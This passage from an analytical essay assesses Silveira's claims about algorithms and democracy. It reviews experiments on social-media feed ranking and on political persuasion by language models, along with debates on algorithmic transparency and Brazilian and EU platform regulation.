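The result counts against the assumption that anyone who sees a rumour comes to believe it. People may have met the same rumours elsewhere, or already been inclined to believe or reject them. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In an earlier presentation, *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes* (2023), the team said it was "unable to detect small to moderate effects" on attitudes. Three weeks of seeing fewer videos also can't undo what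 someone absorbed over several years, and the participants' friends and relatives kept watching them. The experiment tests the modulation hypothesis only indirectly, because it changed what people saw without involving a ranking algorithm.

### Experiments on ranked feeds

The largest direct tests took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both services. They replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for a random part of a sample of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

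A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues, 2023), tested the idea of the filter bubble. About half of what the median user saw came from like-minded sources. The researchers cut this material by about a third for some of 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including views of the candidates. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. This is strong evidence against the view that bubbles are the main danger, but not against Silveira's equity hypothesis.

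Both results weaken, but don't refute, the claim that ranking strongly shapes opinion within a single campaign. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election that reduced untrustworthy news, so the usual feed in the experiment contained less of it than at other times. Experiments of this design also can't isolate how ranking affects what gets posted, because the researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people while the rest of the country kept the algorithm. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and newspapers will produce more of them, and these will appear in chronological feeds too.

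Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since found that reordering people's feeds can change how they feel about the other party. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues wrote software that reordered feeds in the browser, without the company's cooperation. For ten days during the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 participants saw either more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Those who saw more felt colder towards the other party and those who saw fewer felt warmer, in each case by more than two points on a 100-point scale.

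This is good evidence that ranking can change feelings without anyone writing a new message, which is the core of the modulation hypothesis. It also shows that outsiders can measure some effects of a platform they can't inspect. But the shift was small and similar for Democrats and Republicans, so we can't infer from it whether ranking gives either party an unfair advantage.

Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, come closer to the equity hypothesis. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of their opinions to the right and made them nearly five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Party loyalty and hostility to the other side did not change significantly.

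Moving people in the other direction, from the algorithm to a chronological feed, had no comparable effect. The researchers traced this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media, and users began to follow the conservative activists they saw more often. Those accounts stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was switched off. This may help explain the null results at Meta, where the experiment also switched off an algorithm that people had used for years.

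On X, a change in the algorithm altered the relative reach of political camps while the voters stayed the same. This is one kind of evidence needed to support the equity hypothesis. It doesn't show that the effect carries over to other platforms or to Brazil, or that the company intended the advantage, since a program that promotes whatever gets a response could produce the same result. People can also change their minds about which issues matter without changing their votes. Bolsonaro won by ten points in 2018, so about one in twenty of those who voted for a candidate would have had to switch to his opponent to produce a tie.

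### Does tailoring a message help?

Microtargeting rests on the idea that a message works better when it suits the recipient. Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested this with political advertisements in survey experiments. They measured which advertisements worked on which kinds of people, then used the results to choose one for each new participant. When all the messages concerned the same policy, this targeting was on average at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternative strategies. However, the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested. Matching people on more than one characteristic added nothing, so a campaign could get the benefit from a single fact such as party or age, without a detailed psychological profile.

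Language models remove a practical obstacle to microtargeting because they can write a separate message for every voter. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, personal details about some of their 8,587 participants so that it could tailor messages to them. GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but tailoring didn't make them more so. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

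Personal data may be more useful for persuasion in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had its opponent's personal details, the odds that the person would move towards its position were 81 per cent higher than against a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

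A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Even in conversation, personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with information, increased persuasion considerably more but also tended to make its claims less accurate.

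These trials cast doubt on the idea that a campaign can find the particular words that will persuade each voter. But they measure opinions soon after people read a message or finish a conversation at researchers' request, whereas a real voter may delete a stranger's message unread. They also don't test another use of personal data, deciding whom to contact. A campaign can save money by ignoring firm opponents, or concentrate on getting its own supporters to the polls. If untailored messages persuade nearly as well as tailored ones, a party that can send ten times as many as its rival has an advantage even when every voter receives the same text.

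## The demand for transparent algorithms and the book's reception

Silveira's main objection to secret algorithms is that their opacity is undemocratic, regardless of how many votes they change. On page 78, in a passage that Durão and Pinto quote, he writes that democratic theory never recommended opacity for governments and other structures of great power, especially private ones that put profit before the public interest. He concludes that it is impossible to regard the hidden distribution of content on social networks as democratic, and adds that the modulation of public opinion is a great danger to democracy.

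Only the last of these statements predicts harm, so experiments on ranked feeds can test only that one. The others are about whether anyone should hold so much power without outside checks.

### Power without outside checks

If officials counted votes in a locked room, the losers would have a fair complaint even if every announced result were correct, because they could not tell an honest count from a rigged one. Similarly, a party whose posts do badly on a platform can't tell whether users were bored or the company pushed the posts down. Evidence that the feed had little effect at the last election is only partly reassuring, since the company can change the ranking before the next one.

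In his article on regulation, Silveira links transparency and accountability to a long debate about the state, and cites the Italian political philosopher Norberto Bobbio. Bobbio described democracy as the exercise of public power in public, and counted the survival of "invisible power" among its broken promises. Roberto Bueno Pinto's *Política e transparência* (2018) similarly describes powerful invisible bodies that coordinate elected institutions.

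"Never" is too strong, though. Democracies keep the ballot secret, and most accept some secrecy for juries, diplomats and armed forces. A court or parliamentary committee can usually examine at least part of what the public can't see. A more defensible principle is that everyone with great power should face some outside check, and that is enough for Silveira's purpose.

Transparency is harder to demand of companies than of governments. A newspaper does not have to publish the minutes of its editorial meetings, and a law forcing it to do so would threaten press freedom. Silveira therefore has to show that platforms hold a kind of power that calls for public checks. His argument still holds if their effects in a particular election are found to be small, but it would fail if platforms were proven unable to influence opinion. Small effects also make it harder to justify requiring a company to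 give up personalised feeds than requiring it to admit an auditor, which is a much lighter burden.

Silveira's most convincing examples concern the state. In the article on responsibility, he asks how a public health service could let a neural network schedule urgent appointments, or how a court could set sentences using calculations that the defence lawyer cannot contest. The slides he showed to deputies in April 2019 mention COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A defendant is entitled to reasons and can't choose another court, whereas someone who dislikes a feed can leave the platform, although leaving is hard if friends and political groups stay there.

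### What Silveira wants opened, and to whom

In one chapter of the book, Silveira asks whether algorithms can serve democracy. In the article on responsibility, he is sceptical but leaves some room for hope. He draws on the American writer Lewis Mumford's idea that some technologies are authoritarian and others democratic. Environmentalists in the 1970s similarly argued that nuclear power needs guards and central command, while anyone can use solar power. Silveira places deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, nearer to nuclear power, because large companies have most of the data and computing capacity it requires. He wants governments to regulate it and open it to non-market uses.

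In the passage on page 78, Silveira does not say who should inspect what. He was more specific in the slides for the deputies, four months before the book appeared. He adapted a set of published principles for accountable algorithms, which cover several demands that people often lump together as "transparency".

Silveira added the demand for open code himself, as one might expect from a long-standing campaigner for free software. The English original of the principles calls for detailed documentation, permissive terms of use and suitable APIs (interfaces that let outside programs query a system), but does not mention open code.

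He also wants companies to explain algorithmic decisions, and the data behind them, to users in non-technical terms. In the article on regulation, Silveira quotes the media researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos, who wants companies to state an algorithm's purpose and name the people who control it. Diakopoulos hopes these people would feel more responsible if their names were public. In his slides, Silveira similarly calls for every project to have someone in charge of dealing with harmful effects.

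He names civil society organisations and universities as auditors alongside the competent authorities. Universities would need access to data as well as permission to investigate, which is presumably why he mentions APIs. The article on regulation also reports the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale's proposal to audit the data that a system handles. Pasquale argues that a learned model may be too complex for a person to understand, but that its data records are not, and that other algorithms could help to check them.

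Silveira's support for public oversight is clearest in a column for *Folha de S.Paulo* in January 2021, two weeks after Facebook and Twitter shut out Donald Trump. The newspaper had asked whether technology companies have the right to exclude users, and Silveira answered no. In the passage Durão and Pinto quote, he says democratic societies need to supervise the platforms "instead of being controlled by them", and that the companies cannot be above the constitution.

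Checking the equity hypothesis requires comparing reach across millions of feeds, so auditors and researchers with access to data are much more useful for this than published code or individual explanations. If a platform tells a user that she sees a post because she liked similar ones, she learns something about her own feed, but not whether one party's posts reach more people than another's.

### Secrets, cheating and unreadable models

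In the slides, Silveira follows Pasquale in listing three reasons why companies keep their algorithms closed: trade secrecy, intellectual property and the protection of their operations. The first two are good reasons to withhold the code from competitors, but weaker reasons to refuse an auditor bound to confidentiality, since tax inspectors and drug regulators routinely handle commercial secrets. A company also cannot claim secrecy for what its patents already disclose.

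The third reason, that disclosure would help people cheat, is more serious. If a company announces that its feed favours posts that get many replies in their first hour, a campaign can pay people to reply quickly. Professional marketers already discover such rules by trial and error, so secrecy mainly hides them from ordinary users, but an exact formula would still make cheating easier. This is a strong objection to publishing every weight in the ranking, but a weaker one to explaining the main criteria in plain terms, and it barely applies to a confidential audit.

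Learned models raise a different difficulty, which Silveira discusses through the work of the anthropologist Nick Seaver. Seaver thinks it naive to expect that opening the code would show how an algorithm "really" works. Large teams write these systems, no engineer understands the whole system, and the results change as new data come in. In March 2023, for example, Twitter published much of its recommendation code without the trained models or the data. Finding out how the feed affected users still required an experiment.

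Silveira accepts much of this but replies that the political problem remains. If nobody can explain a system, he asks, how can a democratic state use it for decisions of public importance? This is a good argument for keeping such systems out of courtrooms, but it is less helpful with feeds, where the objection is a reason to find a better method of inspection. Outsiders can often test what a system does without understanding how it works. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica did this without having the code for COMPAS. It compared the program's scores with defendants' later records and reported a racial disparity. Silveira cites the investigation in his slides.

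He also worries that companies could use obscurity as an excuse. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 200 specialists objected in an open letter that the proposal overrated what robots could do. Silveira feared that the proposal would free developers and owners from liability, and he wants the law to hold whoever created, maintained or bought the system responsible. Machado reports a related warning by the media scholar Taina Bucher that calling algorithms "black boxes" can benefit companies, because researchers may stop trying to study what they believe is unknowable.

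### The Marco Civil and the laws on false news

Silveira wants stronger regulation, but he does not support every law aimed at platforms. In April 2020 he told Padilha and Facioli that the Marco Civil was the best internet law in any country, though it had gaps. Its drafting included two rounds of public consultation with more than 2,000 contributions. He complained that people who "naively" wanted to fight false news were now attacking basic rights in the law, and predicted that destroying those rights would have the opposite effect.

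He valued the law's requirement that anyone seeking to force a company to remove content or identify a user first obtain a court order. His summary makes the protection sound wider than it was. Leal and Vasconcelos explain in *Da espiral do silêncio à barbárie digital* that Article 19 made a platform's liability for users' posts depend on a court order to remove them. It did not stop a company from choosing to delete posts itself. Leal and Vasconcelos object that automated systems often delete posts before the author can respond, and they propose duties of transparency, judicial supervision and effective channels of appeal. Silveira's 2021 column also concerned this power of private companies.

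The two positions are consistent, because Silveira opposes letting either the police or a company decide alone what people may say. The Marco Civil also limits private control over the network itself through net neutrality, which bars the company that owns the cables from slowing down or favouring traffic according to its content or type. The law has no equivalent rule for feeds, and could not simply copy this one, because a feed has to put one post above another.

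### The rules in Brazil and Europe

Brazil's 2018 data protection law gives individuals part of what Silveira wants. Under Article 20, a person can ask for a review of a fully automated decision that affects their interests, and for clear information about the criteria used. The company may withhold trade secrets, in which case the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. However, the law does not guarantee that a human will do the review, because President Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019. It is also unclear whether ranking a post counts as a "decision" under Article 20. Even a person whose request succeeded would learn only how the system treated them, while Silveira's complaint on page 78 is about the public as a whole.

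Bill 2630, known as the fake news bill, would have gone further on platforms. A senator introduced it in May 2020, a month after Silveira's warning to Padilha and Facioli. A working group's report for the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, describes provisions on advertising and paid promotion, a ban on automated accounts that do not identify themselves, and a right to appeal against removals. The bill also allowed for requiring platforms to confirm users' identities. This would have made users more visible to the companies, whereas Silveira wants the reverse. The bill stalled in the lower house in 2023.

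The Supreme Court then changed the law without Congress, ruling by eight votes to three in June 2025 that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. For much unlawful content, a platform can now be liable if it ignores a complaint, even without a court order, although the old rule still applies to offences against a person's honour and to private messaging. The court presumed platforms liable for unlawful material in paid or boosted posts, or in posts spread by bot networks, and ordered annual transparency reports. The provisions on boosting and bots concern distribution, but most of the ruling is about which posts platforms must remove. The ruling ended part of the protection Silveira had defended in 2020 and did little to reveal how feeds rank posts.

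Electoral rules are stricter about advertising. Since 2024 the TSE's resolution on campaign propaganda has banned deepfakes, required labels on material made with artificial intelligence and obliged platforms that sell political advertisements to keep a public archive of them. The court revises the resolution before each election and also based the rules for October 2026 on it. This kind of record, showing who paid for an advertisement and whom it was meant to reach, was missing in 2018. But the archives cover only paid messages, and Google responded to the rules in 2024 by refusing political advertisements in Brazil.

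The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to the list in Silveira's slides. It requires platforms to explain the main criteria of their recommendation systems in plain language. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that is not based on profiling, assess the risks they pose to elections, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to internal data. The Act does not require platforms to publish their code. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

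European audits differ from those Silveira had in mind, because the platforms choose and pay the auditors. In the article on regulation, Silveira notes that regulation creates a market for consultants and auditors. He searched Google for specialists in Brazil's new data protection law and got 14.7 million results, compared with 7.8 million for environmental law. Such counts are unreliable, but the concern is reasonable, because an auditor who depends on a platform for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The researchers' right of access matters partly because it lets people outside that market check the same systems.

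### Readers and citations

Reviews of the book are hard to find in journals or newspapers. A bookselling site that lists the English edition shows no reader reviews or comments. Reviewers may have overlooked the book because it is a short essay sold only as an e-book, so the lack of reviews is weak evidence about its quality.

Silveira's most substantial public discussion of the book is his interview with Padilha and Facioli. They asked for empirical examples of data collection but did not dispute the three hypotheses.

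Among academic readers, Durão and Pinto make the fullest use of Silveira's book. They build on his account of how algorithms threaten democracy with an argument from Brazilian constitutional law. They write that fundamental rights also apply between private parties and that the constitution gives property a social function. They infer that companies have a social function too, and so must reconcile profit with the interests of the people their business affects. This leads them to corporate social responsibility, "corporate citizenship" and partnerships between government and business to investigate algorithms.

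Silveira would probably find this too trusting. He wants public supervision, and in the article on regulation he quotes Pasquale's advice to distrust the platforms' self-regulation. A company that accepts a social responsibility can still decide what that involves, but an auditor with legal powers can contradict it. Durão and Pinto do describe an algorithm in public service, a model built by the United Nations Development Programme and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain that simulates a government's spending choices and helps officials set priorities. The model could make budgets more effective, but its value to democracy depends on whether citizens can question its recommendations.

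They review books, articles and documents but do not test Silveira's hypotheses. They treat the spread of false news during the pandemic as a demonstration that algorithms affect how people form opinions, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much of it spread because of ranking. De Marco, Lemes and Chiesse likewise cite the book as if it had settled the matter. Silveira does something similar when he cites his own book for the statement that companies increasingly use algorithms to predict and modulate behaviour.

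Other Brazilian scholars have continued to make arguments close to Silveira's. In *Algoritmos e democracia*, Gobbi and Andrade (2025) want attention to move from content to the infrastructure that distributes it, and they call for transparency, explanations and shared responsibility. They did not necessarily take these ideas from his book. They selected 38 texts from 128 search results and concluded that algorithmic modulation replaces reasoned debate with the prediction of behaviour. They based this conclusion on their interpretation of texts and legal documents, and did not measure what any platform showed its users.
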